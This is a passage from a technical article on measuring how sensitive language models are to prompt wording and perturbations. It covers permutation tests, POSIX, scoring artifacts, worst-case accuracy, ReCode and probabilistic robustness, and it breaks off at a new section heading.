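1. Sample 20 answers to the original prompt and 20 to the perturbed one.
2. Use an embedding model to calculate the cosine similarity of every pair of original answers. These 190 similarities are the no-effect distribution, which describes how much the answers vary when nothing has changed.
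3. Calculate the similarity of each original answer to each perturbed answer, which gives 400 more values.
4. Measure how far apart the two sets of similarities are. Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and has a fixed maximum. The result is the effect size.
5. Find out how often chance alone would produce an effect that large. Shuffle the 40 answers, deal them into two groups of 20, and repeat the calculation many times.

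The last step gives the p-value:

p = (1 + number of shuffles with an effect at least as large) ÷ (1 + number of shuffles)

If 19 of 999 shuffles produce an effect at least as large as the real one, p is 20/1,000 = 0.02. By the usual standard of 0.05, the perturbation changed the answers.

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) shuffles the answers, whereas the 2024 version shuffled the similarities between them. The reason for the change is that the similarities aren't independent, as one unusual answer affects every pair that includes it. The newer version also adjusts for testing many perturbations. With 20 harmless paraphrases and a threshold of 0.05, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. Dividing the threshold by 20 lowers it to 0.0025, and a p-value that low requires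 at least 399 shuffles.

In the 2024 experiments, Rauba and colleagues paraphrased a question and measured the share of paraphrases that significantly changed the answers. It was 5% for GPT-3.5, 15% for GPT-4, 25% for Llama 3.1-8B and 45% for a small model built to write prompts for image generators. A significance threshold of 0.05 produces 5% false alarms when nothing has changed, so GPT-3.5 showed no sign of sensitivity. But the results varied too much between repetitions to rank the models. GPT-4's 15%, for example, has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points.

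The effect sizes ranged only from 0.22 for GPT-3.5 to 0.29 for the image-prompt model. An effect size is informative only when compared with the value that the shuffled answers produce, because two small random samples will nearly always differ somewhat. For the same reason, an effect size of 0.22 does not mean that 22% of the meaning changed.

The newer paper also tests whether answers change when they should. Rauba and colleagues asked models for advice on heart disease and altered the patient's description. A new name shouldn't affect the advice, but a new cholesterol level or diabetes diagnosis might need to. A model does well if it often responds to relevant changes and seldom to irrelevant ones. The best model depended on how many responses to irrelevant changes the tester would accept. Phi-3 was best at a limit of 1%, and Mistral-7B was best at 5%.

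DBPA's results still depend on the choice of similarity measure. In another experiment, Rauba and colleagues put instructions such as "Act as a doctor" or "Act as a comedian" before a medical question. With OpenAI's older embedding model, three of eight roles changed the answers significantly, and none of those three was medical. With each of three other embedding models, all eight roles did, including "doctor" and "nurse". The comedian and the child still had larger effects than the medical roles, so the ranking of roles was broadly similar across models, but whether "Act as a doctor" had a significant effect depended on the model. A significant result also doesn't prove harm, since the new answers may be just as good.

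### The probabilities behind the answers

Sampling many answers is a roundabout way of finding out what a model is likely to write. A tester with access to the model's probabilities can measure them directly. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, take several prompts with the same intent, collect the model's answer to each one, and calculate how probable each answer would have been under the other prompts. For N prompts x₁ to x_N with answers y₁ to y_N, the sensitivity is:

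ψ = 1/(N(N − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) × |log(P(yⱼ | xᵢ) ÷ P(yⱼ | xⱼ))|

P(yⱼ | xᵢ) is the probability that the model writes answer j after prompt i, and Lⱼ is the number of tokens in that answer. The prompt sensitivity index, POSIX, is the average of ψ over a dataset.

For example, two wordings of a question might each get a ten-token answer. The answer to wording 1 has a probability of 0.02 after wording 1 and 0.005 after wording 2. The natural logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is 1.39, or 0.139 per token. The answer to wording 2 has a probability of 0.03 after wording 2 and 0.015 after wording 1, which gives 0.069 per token. The sensitivity is the average of the two per-token values, 0.104. It would be 0 if the wording did not affect the probabilities.

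The index can detect changes that accuracy misses. If one model gives the same wrong answer to every wording and another gives a different wrong answer each time, both score 0% for accuracy, but POSIX should be higher for the second model. POSIX also rises if the answer stays the same but the model becomes less confident in it. Like the other label-free measures, it doesn't measure whether the answers are right.

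Chatterjee and colleagues found that the most disruptive perturbation depended on the task. For the chat version of Llama 3-8B, changing the template (the layout around the question) gave a POSIX of 1.05 on multiple-choice questions, compared with 0.13 for paraphrasing. On open-ended instructions, paraphrasing had the larger effect, with a POSIX of 0.41 compared with 0.15 for template changes. A robustness result from a multiple-choice test may therefore be a poor predictor of how the same model behaves on an open-ended task, such as writing a letter. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions weren't reliably less sensitive, but adding even one worked example to the prompt nearly always reduced sensitivity.

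POSIX has two weaknesses for long answers. It uses the probabilities of exact strings, so a prompt that makes the model more likely to write "pills" than "tablets" can raise the index without changing the advice. Dividing by length can also hide an important change. If a new wording makes the word "two" 50 times less likely in a 100-token answer and affects nothing else, that answer contributes only 0.04. Testers also need the model's probability for an answer they supply, and many commercial services don't provide it.

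### When the scoring program causes the drop

Some apparent changes in a model come from the program that marks its answers. In the pencil problem, a program that looks for "8" will accept "8 euros" and reject "eight euros". If a new prompt leads the model to write numbers as words, its score falls even though its arithmetic is as good as before.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts arises in this way. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates each, and compared conventional scoring with a model judge. The judge is a second language model that is given the question, the right answer and the response, and checks whether the response matches the answer. For multiple-choice questions, conventional scoring compares the probabilities that the model gives to the options and ignores the written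 response.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, conventional scores for Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The rankings of four open-weight models also became more consistent across templates, with their average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On the much harder GPQA questions, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50, so the order of those models still depended heavily on the template.

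The conventional program's rigid rules caused the problem, so better rules can fix it without a judge. On a mathematics benchmark, the program could recognise equivalent expressions, such as a fraction and its simplified form, and its rankings were about as stable as the judge's (0.96 for both).

Hua and colleagues also had people mark one model's answers, under all 12 templates, to a sample of 50 questions per benchmark. Only 73% of the questions got the same verdict every time, and on GPQA only 52% did. They present this as evidence that templates hardly affect correctness, which seems too strong for GPQA. Requiring 12 identical verdicts is a demanding test, though. If each template had an independent 2.6% chance of changing the result, about 73% of questions would get the same verdict all 12 times. The human marks are compatible with very stable average scores, but they don't support the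 claim that scoring explains nearly all the sensitivity of individual answers.

The study's templates changed the instructions and the answer format but left the questions alone, so it has little bearing on typos or paraphrases of the question itself. Other evidence suggests that some drops are real. Romanou and colleagues found a drop of 2 to 3 points in Claude Opus 4.5 even after excluding responses from which they couldn't extract an answer. Their programming test ran the model's code, so rigid matching of phrases can't explain the collapse there. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) supplies a dataset of slight rewordings chosen to expose sensitivity, and reports that models can generate such variations but can't tell which will work best. *ProSA* (2024) extends the testing to open-ended requests on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena Hard, though with only three versions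 of each prompt because of the cost. Rigid scoring seems to explain many of the most dramatic effects of templates, but much less of the damage from altered questions.

Model judges make mistakes of their own, and these can affect a drop rate in either direction. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 2% of right answers and wrongly accepts 10% of wrong ones. Then:

Measured drop = true drop × (1 − share of right answers rejected − share of wrong answers accepted)

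Model A's accuracy would appear to fall from 89.2% to 71.6% instead of from 90% to 70%. The measured drop would be 17.6 points instead of 20, and the PDR would be 0.20 instead of 0.22. But the formula assumes the judge is equally reliable before and after perturbation. If perturbed prompts lead to unusual phrasing, and the judge rejects 7% of right answers phrased that way, a model whose true accuracy stayed at 90% would seem to lose 4.5 points.

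Hua and colleagues compared two judges on ARC-Challenge. Most results were almost identical, but the standard deviation of Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores across templates was 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini was the judge and 2.0 points when Gemini 2.0 Flash judged its own answers. Most of the instability under self-judging seems to come from the judging. These judges also had an easy task, since they compared each response with a known answer. Grading a letter or a summary without one leaves more room for error, including a preference for a particular style. The safest check is to have people mark a sample of clean and perturbed answers without knowing which is which, and to calculate the judge's error rates separately for the two groups.

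## What does worst-case accuracy measure, and can testing find it?

An average lets a model make up for failing on one version of a question by succeeding on another. Worst-case accuracy doesn't. A question counts as right only if the model answers it correctly in its original form and under every perturbation in the set. If a model solves the pencil problem in its clean, misspelt and paraphrased versions but fails once the brother's stamps appear, an average gives it three quarters of the credit and worst-case accuracy gives it none. For n questions:

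Worst-case accuracy = (1/n) × Σ min correct(x′), where the minimum runs over all x′ in S(x)

S(x) is the perturbation set of question x, including x itself, and correct(x′) is 1 if the model answers version x′ correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The minimum of correct(x′) over S(x) is 0 if the model gets any version wrong.

### Right answers that can break

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the worst-case error of a classifier into two parts:

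Worst-case error = clean error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that an allowed change can push across the boundary between its labels. In a text benchmark, it is the share of questions that the model answers correctly in their original form but gets wrong under some perturbation. Adding the share that it gets wrong in their original form gives exactly the worst-case error, because each failure belongs to one of these two groups and none belongs to both.

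Dividing the breakable share by the clean accuracy gives the PDR for worst-case accuracy:

Worst-case PDR = 1 − (worst-case accuracy ÷ clean accuracy) = breakable share ÷ clean accuracy

This is the probability that a right answer, picked at random, can be broken by some perturbation in the set. A rate of decline and a worst-case definition of robustness therefore coincide here. The ordinary PDR has no such meaning, because newly right answers cancel some of the losses. In the earlier significance test, Model A lost 23 right answers out of 90 and gained 3, while Model B lost 20 out of 50 and gained 10. Treating the original and the perturbed version as the whole set gives:

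| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 50% |
| Perturbed accuracy | 70% | 40% |
| Worst-case accuracy | 67% | 30% |
| Ordinary PDR | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Worst-case PDR | 0.26 | 0.40 |

Model B looked slightly more robust only because its ten lucky gains offset half of its losses. The worst-case PDR can't be negative, so a few large gains can no longer distort an average. It is still undefined for a model with no right answers and still 0 for a model that always answers "B".

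Zhang and colleagues also give an example in which a perfect classifier gets the worst possible score. They divide a line into strips with alternating labels, each as wide as the largest allowed change. A classifier that labels every point correctly has a clean error of 0% and a worst-case error of 100%, since an allowed change can always move a point into a neighbouring strip. A classifier that always answers "positive" has an error of 50% on both measures. But a point that crosses into the next strip also has a new true label, so the perfect classifier's new answer is correct. The formula counts this as an error because it compares the new answer with the original label, which is the corrupted-instance definition from the comparison by Diochnos and colleagues. Worst-case accuracy therefore makes sense only if no allowed change alters the true label.

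### The order of averaging

Suppose a test has three questions and three prompt wordings, and each wording fails on a different question:

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Right under all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | Wrong | Right | Right | No |
| Question 2 | Right | Wrong | Right | No |
| Question 3 | Right | Right | Wrong | No |
| Score | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

Worst-prompt accuracy is the accuracy of the wording that scores lowest over the whole test, here 2/3. Worst-case accuracy, computed from the same nine answers, is 0. It takes the minimum over wordings for each question and then averages over questions, while worst-prompt accuracy averages first.

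Worst-case accuracy can't be higher than average accuracy, and the scores on the individual wordings limit the gap between them. If a model scores 90% on each of three wordings, it fails 10% of the questions under each one. Its worst-case accuracy is 90% if it fails the same questions every time and 70% if it fails entirely different ones each time.

Worst-prompt accuracy suits a developer who will write one instruction and use it for every input. Worst-case accuracy is closer to what happens with a chatbot whose users each word their own question, since a wording that fails for one user may work for another.

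Published studies use both measures, often without making the difference clear. *PromptRobust* falls under worst-prompt accuracy because it paired each damaged instruction with every item in a dataset, although its headline drop rates are averages over many such instructions. The drops in *Brittlebench* also fall under worst-prompt accuracy, because Romanou and colleagues applied one type of change at a time to the whole benchmark and reported the type with the lowest score. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 72.1% under its worst word-level change. Its score would be the same or lower if a question counted as correct only when the model answered it correctly under all six word-level changes.

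*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large benchmark known as HELM, takes the minimum score for each question separately. It limits this test to classification, question answering and information retrieval, because when a task calls for a long piece of writing, it is hard to specify how the reference answer should change with the input. HELM also includes edits that alter the meaning, to check whether the model's answer changes when it should.

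### Eleven wordings of one request

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, also took the minimum score for each request, although the title might suggest a single worst prompt for all requests. They objected that earlier studies varied only the general instruction, whereas real users mix instruction and content in one message. They used GPT-4 to write ten paraphrases of each request in a small benchmark of everyday tasks, and people checked and corrected the paraphrases for meaning and fluency.

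The outputs were free text, so there was no answer key. GPT-4 Turbo instead compared each answer with one of its own and estimated the probability that the tested model's answer was better. A score of 50 means that the two are equally good. For every request, Cao and colleagues recorded the lowest and highest scores over the 11 wordings, then averaged each over all requests:

| Model | Original wording | Average wording | Lowest per request | Highest per request |
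|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 17.5 | 20.0 | 5.4 | 39.9 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 29.6 | 31.0 | 8.7 | 62.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 25.6 | 19.5 | 5.4 | 43.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 27.5 | 24.0 | 4.8 | 52.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 32.2 | 29.2 | 9.4 | 54.9 |

Llama 2 70B scored slightly higher than GPT-4 Turbo with the best-scoring wording of each request and far lower with the worst-scoring wording. Larger Llama models had higher average scores than smaller ones, but their scores varied at least as much between wordings. These models are now several generations old, and some of the variation could come from the judge that scored the responses.

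Cao and colleagues raised the lowest score by combining the wordings. The model wrote a single answer, choosing each token by averaging its next-token probabilities over all 11 versions of the request. This gave Llama 2 70B a score of 31.4, close to its original 32.2, but took several times as much computation. The lowest score rose automatically because every wording in the set now led to the same answer. A user's own wording would have a different set of paraphrases, which might lead to another answer.

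### Code: free output with a clear test

Among long, free-text outputs, worst-case accuracy is easiest to apply to code, because a tester can run it. The usual score is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k generated programs passes all the tests for a problem. *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) adapted pass@k to perturbed prompts.

They make s altered versions of each prompt and generate n programs for every version. Round 1 contains the first program for each version, round 2 the second, and so on. A round succeeds only if all s programs in it pass. If r of the n rounds succeed, the score for the problem is:

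Robust pass@k = 1 − C(n − r, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If two of ten rounds succeed, robust pass@1 is 1 − 8/10 = 0.20 and robust pass@3 is 1 − 56/120 = 0.53. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

The grouping into rounds is arbitrary when the programs are random samples. If a model's programs pass half the time whatever the wording, all five programs pass in only one round out of 32 on average, and the model looks extremely fragile. Wang and colleagues avoided this in their main results by generating one program per version and always choosing the most probable token. Robust pass@1 is then the share of problems that the model solves in every version.

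The perturbations changed the docstring (the plain-language description of what the program should do), the function name, the syntax of half-finished code, or its layout. A problem counted as solved for a category only if the model solved all five versions of every kind of change in that category. There were ten kinds of docstring change, so the model had to solve 50 prompts per problem. On the HumanEval benchmark, the accuracy of the largest model, CodeGen-16B, fell from 30.5% to 12.8% under docstring changes. On another benchmark, MBPP, its accuracy fell from 57.1% to 3.8% under syntax changes, a drop rate of 0.93.

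Later work still uses the measure. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) applies it to translating programs from C to Rust, and Rabbi, Ding and Yang (2025), in *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation*, extended ReCode to Java, C++ and JavaScript. Rabbi and colleagues also used much stricter tests, with over 700 checks per problem on average instead of about seven. They scored the same outputs in two ways, requiring success on all five versions of a prompt or on at least three. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B in Java:

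| Part of the prompt changed | Unaltered | All five | Drop rate | Three of five | Drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| Function name | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.08 |
| Syntax | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Layout | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.81 | −0.06 |

For docstrings, the stricter rule makes the drop rate almost four times as large. The difference between 0.47 and 0.27 is the share of cases in which the model solved three or four of the five versions. Whether those cases count as robust depends on how many failures we choose to tolerate.

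The docstring figures appear to be averages over the ten kinds of change. ReCode's even stricter rule, which required success on all ten, would give a third result. Replacing words with synonyms, the most harmful kind of change, left a score of 0.16, so the score under ReCode's rule could be no higher than 0.16 and the drop rate would be at least 0.70.

Averaging hides even more in the syntax category. Adding code that never runs lowered the Java score from 0.77 to 0.03, while each of the other five syntax changes left it at 0.62 or more. This change cut the Java score of each of the six models by at least 87%. The models may share a real weakness, but many of the insertions may also have damaged the prompt, so they are worth checking by hand.

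Neither study includes the original prompt in the set. A model can therefore fail the original and pass all five altered versions, and the drop rate can be negative even under the strict rule. Turning the docstring into ordinary comments raised the Qwen model's JavaScript score from 0.68 to 0.73. To make the drop rate equal the probability that an alteration can turn a right answer into a wrong one, the tester must count only problems that the model also solves in their original form.

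### Why a test gives only an upper bound

If the perturbation set is a list of ten paraphrases and the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, a tester can try all ten and calculate worst-case accuracy exactly. Most sets are far too large for this. Replacing two letters in a question of 100 letters gives about 3.1 million versions (4,950 pairs of positions, with 25 × 25 replacements for each pair). If 31 of them make the model answer incorrectly, 1,000 random tries have about a 1% chance of finding one.

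A question that survives the test may therefore still have a version that breaks it, and trying more versions can only remove questions from the list of survivors:

True worst-case accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy found by testing

Cao and colleagues' results show how the figure falls as testing continues. For Llama 2 70B, they calculated the average lowest score for every possible selection of wordings:

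| Wordings tried | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average lowest score | 29.2 | 21.0 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 11.2 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

They conclude that the scores converge quickly and that ten paraphrases are enough. The curve flattens, but the eleventh wording still lowered the score by more than 5%, so 9.4 is a better measure of the model's minimum on these 11 wordings than of its true minimum. Wang and colleagues likewise found larger drops as they increased the number of versions from one to ten, and chose five to balance the severity of the test against the resources it required.

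When versions of a question are chosen at random, the measured worst-case accuracy also depends on how common the harmful versions are. If each version has a 10% chance of making the model answer incorrectly, the model has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of answering all of five independently chosen versions correctly, and a 0.5% chance of answering all of 50 correctly. Such a test therefore partly measures failure probability, which is a separate definition of robustness. Worst-case accuracies from two studies are comparable only if the studies tried the same number and kinds of versions.

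Cao and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which wordings will hurt a model's performance most, a prediction that would save testers effort. Hardly any wording was the worst for all seven models, and even the three Llama models shared a worst wording for only 2% of requests. The quality of an answer was not consistently related to how predictable the prompt's text was to the model. A small network trained on Llama 2 7B's internal states did little better than chance at picking the better of two wordings. When shown the best and worst wordings of a request and asked which would help it more, Llama 2 70B chose correctly 59% of the time.

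The alternative is to search, using the model's responses to one version to choose the next. HELM left such searches out because they need too many queries. Without them, a good score may only mean that the test was weak. Published defences against attacks have often scored far worse under tests designed for them. Zhang and colleagues report that their own training method kept about 57% of images correct under attack, against at most about 47% for a group of earlier defences. But the 57% is also an upper bound that a stronger attack could lower, and only a proof can give a lower bound. A better search could also change how two models compare, since it might lower one score more than the other.

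### When the measured score is too low

The upper bound holds only if every recorded failure is real. One failure is enough to count a question as wrong, so worst-case accuracy is much more sensitive to mistakes in the test than average accuracy is.

Random variation between runs can look like an effect of wording. With one run per version, a model that answers each of 11 versions correctly in 95% of runs gets all 11 right only 57% of the time. Rabbi and colleagues' results may include some of this effect, because they report a sampling temperature of 0.2, which leaves some randomness in the output. Some of their five versions were also identical, for example when a very short function name allowed only one change. In those cases, the all-five rule tests whether the model succeeds five times in a row on the same prompt.

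A faulty judge has a similar effect. If it wrongly rejects 2% of right answers, a model that answers all 11 versions of each question correctly will lose credit for about 20% of the questions. Faulty perturbations can have an even larger effect. If 2% of altered prompts change the task, and the faults are independent, 64% of problems with 50 prompts each will have at least one faulty prompt. Five annotators checked a sample of ReCode's prompts, and for about 10% of the prompts, no majority agreed that the meaning was exactly the same.

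The tester should therefore rerun each version that changed a right answer to a wrong one, and have a person check that it still asks for the same thing as the original. This takes less work than checking every version, because one confirmed failure is enough to count a question as failed.

### Are worst cases realistic?

Suppose one model fails on 1 in 1,000 wordings of every question, and another fails on every wording of 40% of questions but answers the rest correctly however they are worded. The first model has a worst-case accuracy of 0% and the second 60%. If all wordings are equally likely, the first model is right 99.9% of the time and the second 60% of the time. Nearly every user would be better off with the first model, despite its lower worst-case accuracy.

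Critics can also object that the most harmful inputs are often ones that nobody would write. Wang and colleagues left out searches partly because the inputs they find are hard to keep natural. Even ReCode's random edits lowered the average naturalness rating from 0.92 to 0.75 on HumanEval and 0.80 on MBPP, on a scale from 0 to 1. Cao and colleagues used only fluent paraphrases because a flawed prompt can be expected to reduce performance. This removes the strange inputs, but a rare wording still counts as much as a common one.

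A failure's rarity matters much less when someone is trying to make the model fail. If one wording in 1,000 gets past a spam filter, a spammer who tries 5,000 independent wordings has a 99% chance of finding one that works, and can then send it to millions of people. The filter's average accuracy on ordinary messages doesn't prevent this. The message doesn't have to look natural as long as the recipient can read it, so "fr3e" belongs in the perturbation set even if few honest people would type it.

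But the set has to match what the attacker can do. A spammer can rewrite the whole message, so high worst-case accuracy under two typos may be irrelevant. Attackers also have limits. If a service blocks an account after 20 failed attempts, searching 5,000 wordings is harder, though not impossible for someone with many accounts.

For a homework helper whose users have no reason to attack it, how often each kind of mistake occurs matters more, and worst-case accuracy ignores this. A public chatbot has both ordinary and hostile users, so its developer may need an average over typical spelling mistakes to estimate how well it serves most people, and a worst-case search to find what hostile users could make it do.

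## Can robustness be defined as a probability of failure?

A tester who finds worst-case accuracy too strict can instead measure how often the model fails. Requiring the right behaviour on every input faces a logical objection as well as practical ones. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves that only trivial behaviour can meet this requirement if small steps link all the inputs to one another.

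### A chain of small changes

Suppose a landlord's model labels repair requests as urgent or routine, and the landlord requires it to keep the same label whenever a tenant swaps one word for a similar one. These five requests form a chain of such swaps:

1. Please fix the boiler immediately.
2. Please fix the boiler quickly.
3. Please fix the boiler soon.
4. Please fix the boiler sometime.
5. Please fix the boiler eventually.

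If the model labels the request with "immediately" as urgent, the landlord's rule requires the same label for "quickly", because the two words are similar. The same then applies to "soon", "sometime" and "eventually" in turn. A model that labels the "eventually" request as routine must have changed its label between two similar words, which breaks the rule.

Hornischer counts a behaviour as robust if a model that shows it on any input also shows it on every relevantly similar input. When chains of similar inputs link all the inputs, a robust behaviour must appear on all of them or on none. He states this for images, whose pixels can change gradually, but the proof works for any similarity that links all the inputs this way, including similarity between sentences.

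The landlord could avoid this problem by allowing only swaps that leave the meaning exactly the same, which would exclude swapping "soon" for "sometime" because they differ slightly. The argument applies to looser rules, such as "within three keystrokes" or "close enough in meaning", under which small differences add up. Under such rules, a model could still have a worst-case accuracy of, say, 60% on a fixed test, but it couldn't use both labels and also keep the same label whenever an allowed swap is made, for every possible request.

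Hornischer's main theorem doesn't need the chains. It leaves "trustworthy" undefined and assumes only four principles:

- **Factivity:** If a model shows a behaviour robustly on an input, it shows the behaviour on that input.
- **Robustness:** If a model shows a trustworthy behaviour on an input, it does so robustly.
- **Countermodels:** If a trustworthy behaviour is missing on some input, there is at least one input on which it is robustly missing, meaning that it is missing on all similar inputs too.
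- **Moore-closure** (named after a puzzle in the theory of knowledge): If a behaviour is trustworthy, so is the model's resistance to being tricked into it. A model resists on an input if it either shows the behaviour there already or robustly lacks it.

Together, the four principles imply that a model showing a trustworthy behaviour on one input similar to x must show it on all inputs similar to x, so there can be no boundary between urgent and routine requests. Each principle sounds reasonable on its own. The Countermodels principle, for instance, requires only that some request, such as one to repaint the shed next year, is so clearly routine that no similar request gets the label "urgent".

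To see why, suppose there is a boundary, where the model labels the "soon" request urgent and the "sometime" request routine. The model lacks resistance on the "sometime" request because it answers "urgent" to a similar one. Moore-closure makes resistance a trustworthy behaviour, so by Countermodels there must be an input on which resistance is robustly missing, meaning that it is missing on that input and all similar ones. Since the model lacks resistance on that input, it must answer "urgent" to some similar input. But resistance is missing there too, so the model can't answer "urgent" to it, which is a contradiction. Hornischer adapted this proof from Fitch's paradox, an argument that if every truth can be known, every truth is already known.

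### Three readings of robustness

Hornischer compares three ways to make "robustly" precise:

| Reading | Requirement | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | The behaviour holds within the same fixed distance of every input | Any boundary among inputs linked by small steps |
| Input-dependent | Each input has some safe distance, however small | Countermodels |
| Probabilistic | The behaviour is likely enough among nearby inputs | Factivity in its strict form, and another principle, such as Countermodels |

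The uniform reading satisfies all four principles, so the model has to behave identically across each cluster of linked inputs. This does no harm when urgent and routine requests form separate clusters with a gap between them, but many real tasks have no such gap.

On the input-dependent reading, which Hornischer calls non-uniform, the safe distance can shrink as an input approaches the boundary. He argues that this reading is too weak. A typical image classifier that answers "stop sign" above a fixed probability would count as robust however badly its developers had trained it, because its probabilities change continuously with the pixels. The requirement is even weaker for text. Different texts are at least one keystroke apart, so a safe distance of half a keystroke covers only the original text, and every text model passes.

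On the probabilistic reading, a behaviour is robust at an input if its total probability exceeds a threshold, such as 0.7, where nearby inputs have a higher probability than distant ones. Strict Factivity fails because a model can show a behaviour on most of an input's neighbours but not on the input itself. Giving up strict Factivity isn't enough to avoid the theorem, because the theorem also holds for a weaker version that this reading satisfies under mild conditions. Countermodels also fails in Hornischer's example of a non-trivial behaviour.

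Hornischer also applies the probabilistic reading to the random choice of words in a language model's answers. Suppose a user asks for an interesting fact about Paris, and the answer mentions Paris. The model mentions Paris robustly if a large enough share of its possible answers to the same prompt would also mention it.

Defining robustness as a probability raises a difficulty related to the lottery paradox, since several things may each be likely but unlikely to happen together. If a model has a 95% chance of getting each of ten facts in a letter right, and the errors are independent, the whole letter has only about a 60% chance of being right. If robustness requires a 70% chance of being right, the model is robust about each fact but not about the whole letter. Hornischer considers the probabilistic reading promising but leaves open whether it is satisfactory.

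### From every perturbation to most of them

Probabilistic robustness (PR) is the probability that the output stays acceptable when the perturbation comes at random from a stated distribution:

PR(x) = P(the output for x′ is acceptable), with x′ drawn from D(x)

D(x) is the distribution of altered versions of input x, and the probability of failure is 1 − PR(x). If the model's answers vary between runs, the probability covers that variation too. Any yes-or-no test can define "acceptable", so the definition also works for free-text answers. For the medical assistant, the test could be whether the answer still gives the right dose.

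*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) proposed measuring the probability of failure as an alternative to formal verification, which tries to prove that no allowed input breaks a network. Verification doesn't show how robust a network is once a counterexample has been found, and proving that none exists takes too much computation for many large networks. The paper gives the example of a classifier that recognises objects in front of a self-driving car. The classifier will almost certainly make some mistakes, and the manufacturer needs to know how likely they are. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that the probability of failure is zero if no perturbation in the distribution changes the network's answer, so checking whether a counterexample exists is a special case of measuring this probability.

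Failures can be so rare that random sampling hardly ever finds one. Webb and colleagues therefore search in stages. They draw a batch of inputs, keep those closest to failure, make random variations that are at least as close, and repeat until the batch contains actual failures. If they keep a tenth of the batch at each of six stages, the estimated probability of failure is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The method needs a score that rises gradually as failure approaches, such as the probability the model assigns to a wrong label, so a judge who only marks finished letters right or wrong isn't enough.

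To compare this definition with average and worst-case accuracy, suppose a test has four questions, each with 1,000 equally likely wordings. The model answers 100% of the wordings of one question correctly, 99.9% of another's, 95% of another's and 60% of the last one's. The tester can average these shares or count the questions for which the model fails on no more than a tolerated share ρ of the wordings:

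Accuracy at tolerance ρ = share of questions with PR(x) ≥ 1 − ρ

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Worst-case accuracy (ρ = 0) | 25% |
| Accuracy at ρ = 0.1% | 50% |
| Accuracy at ρ = 5% | 75% |
| Mean PR | 88.7% |

The worst case allows no failures, a tolerance allows a fixed share of failures on each question, and the mean lets successes on one question make up for failures on another. Quantiles work like a tolerance. The 5% quantile of a set of scores is the level that the lowest 5% don't exceed, and the 0% quantile is the minimum. A small tolerance can change the result a lot. The earlier model that failed on 1 in 1,000 wordings of every question has a worst-case accuracy of 0%, but an accuracy of 100% with a tolerance of ρ = 0.1%.

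Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a training method in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*. The usual approach, adversarial training, trains a model on the most harmful perturbations that a program can find, which can make it less accurate on ordinary inputs. Their method aims instead for robustness to most perturbations, by sampling them at random and giving more weight to those with the largest errors. They report a better balance between average and worst-case performance on three sets of images, with much less computation. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which includes this work, adds the theoretical result that learning to withstand all perturbations can require arbitrarily many training examples, while learning to withstand most of them requires no more than ordinary training does.

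### Random noise and deliberate attacks on images

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, tested whether training for probabilistic robustness works better than adversarial training. They compared 13 training methods, using 229 image classifiers, seven datasets and ten network designs. These are results for one network design on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Mean PR, light noise | Mean PR, heavier noise | Accuracy under a strong attack |
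|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 0.0% |
| With random noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0.0% |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 89.9% | 98.7% | 68.3% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 49.2% |

Adversarial training protected against random noise better than the two methods designed for that purpose, and those two gave no protection against the strong attack. Zhang and colleagues cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods of training for probabilistic robustness. But adversarial training lowered accuracy on unperturbed images the most, and its robustness dropped more from training images to new ones.

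The mean PR in these results resembles a drop rate. It covers only images that the network classified correctly without noise, so 100% minus the mean PR is the average share of correct answers that become wrong under noise. Zhang and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a network that keeps giving the same wrong answer isn't robust in any useful sense, and they corrected an earlier evaluation that had included such cases. But mean PR, like the PDR, therefore doesn't reflect clean accuracy. Under light noise, the ordinary network still classifies at least 92.6% of all the images correctly (94.9% × 97.6%), compared with about 83.5% for the adversarially trained one, even though the latter has the higher mean PR. Under heavier noise, the adversarially trained network classifies about 80% correctly, compared with about 45% for the ordinary one.

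These results all concern noise added to pixels, so they don't show that adversarial training would make a language model better at reading ordinary typos.

### The spread of scores over prompt wordings

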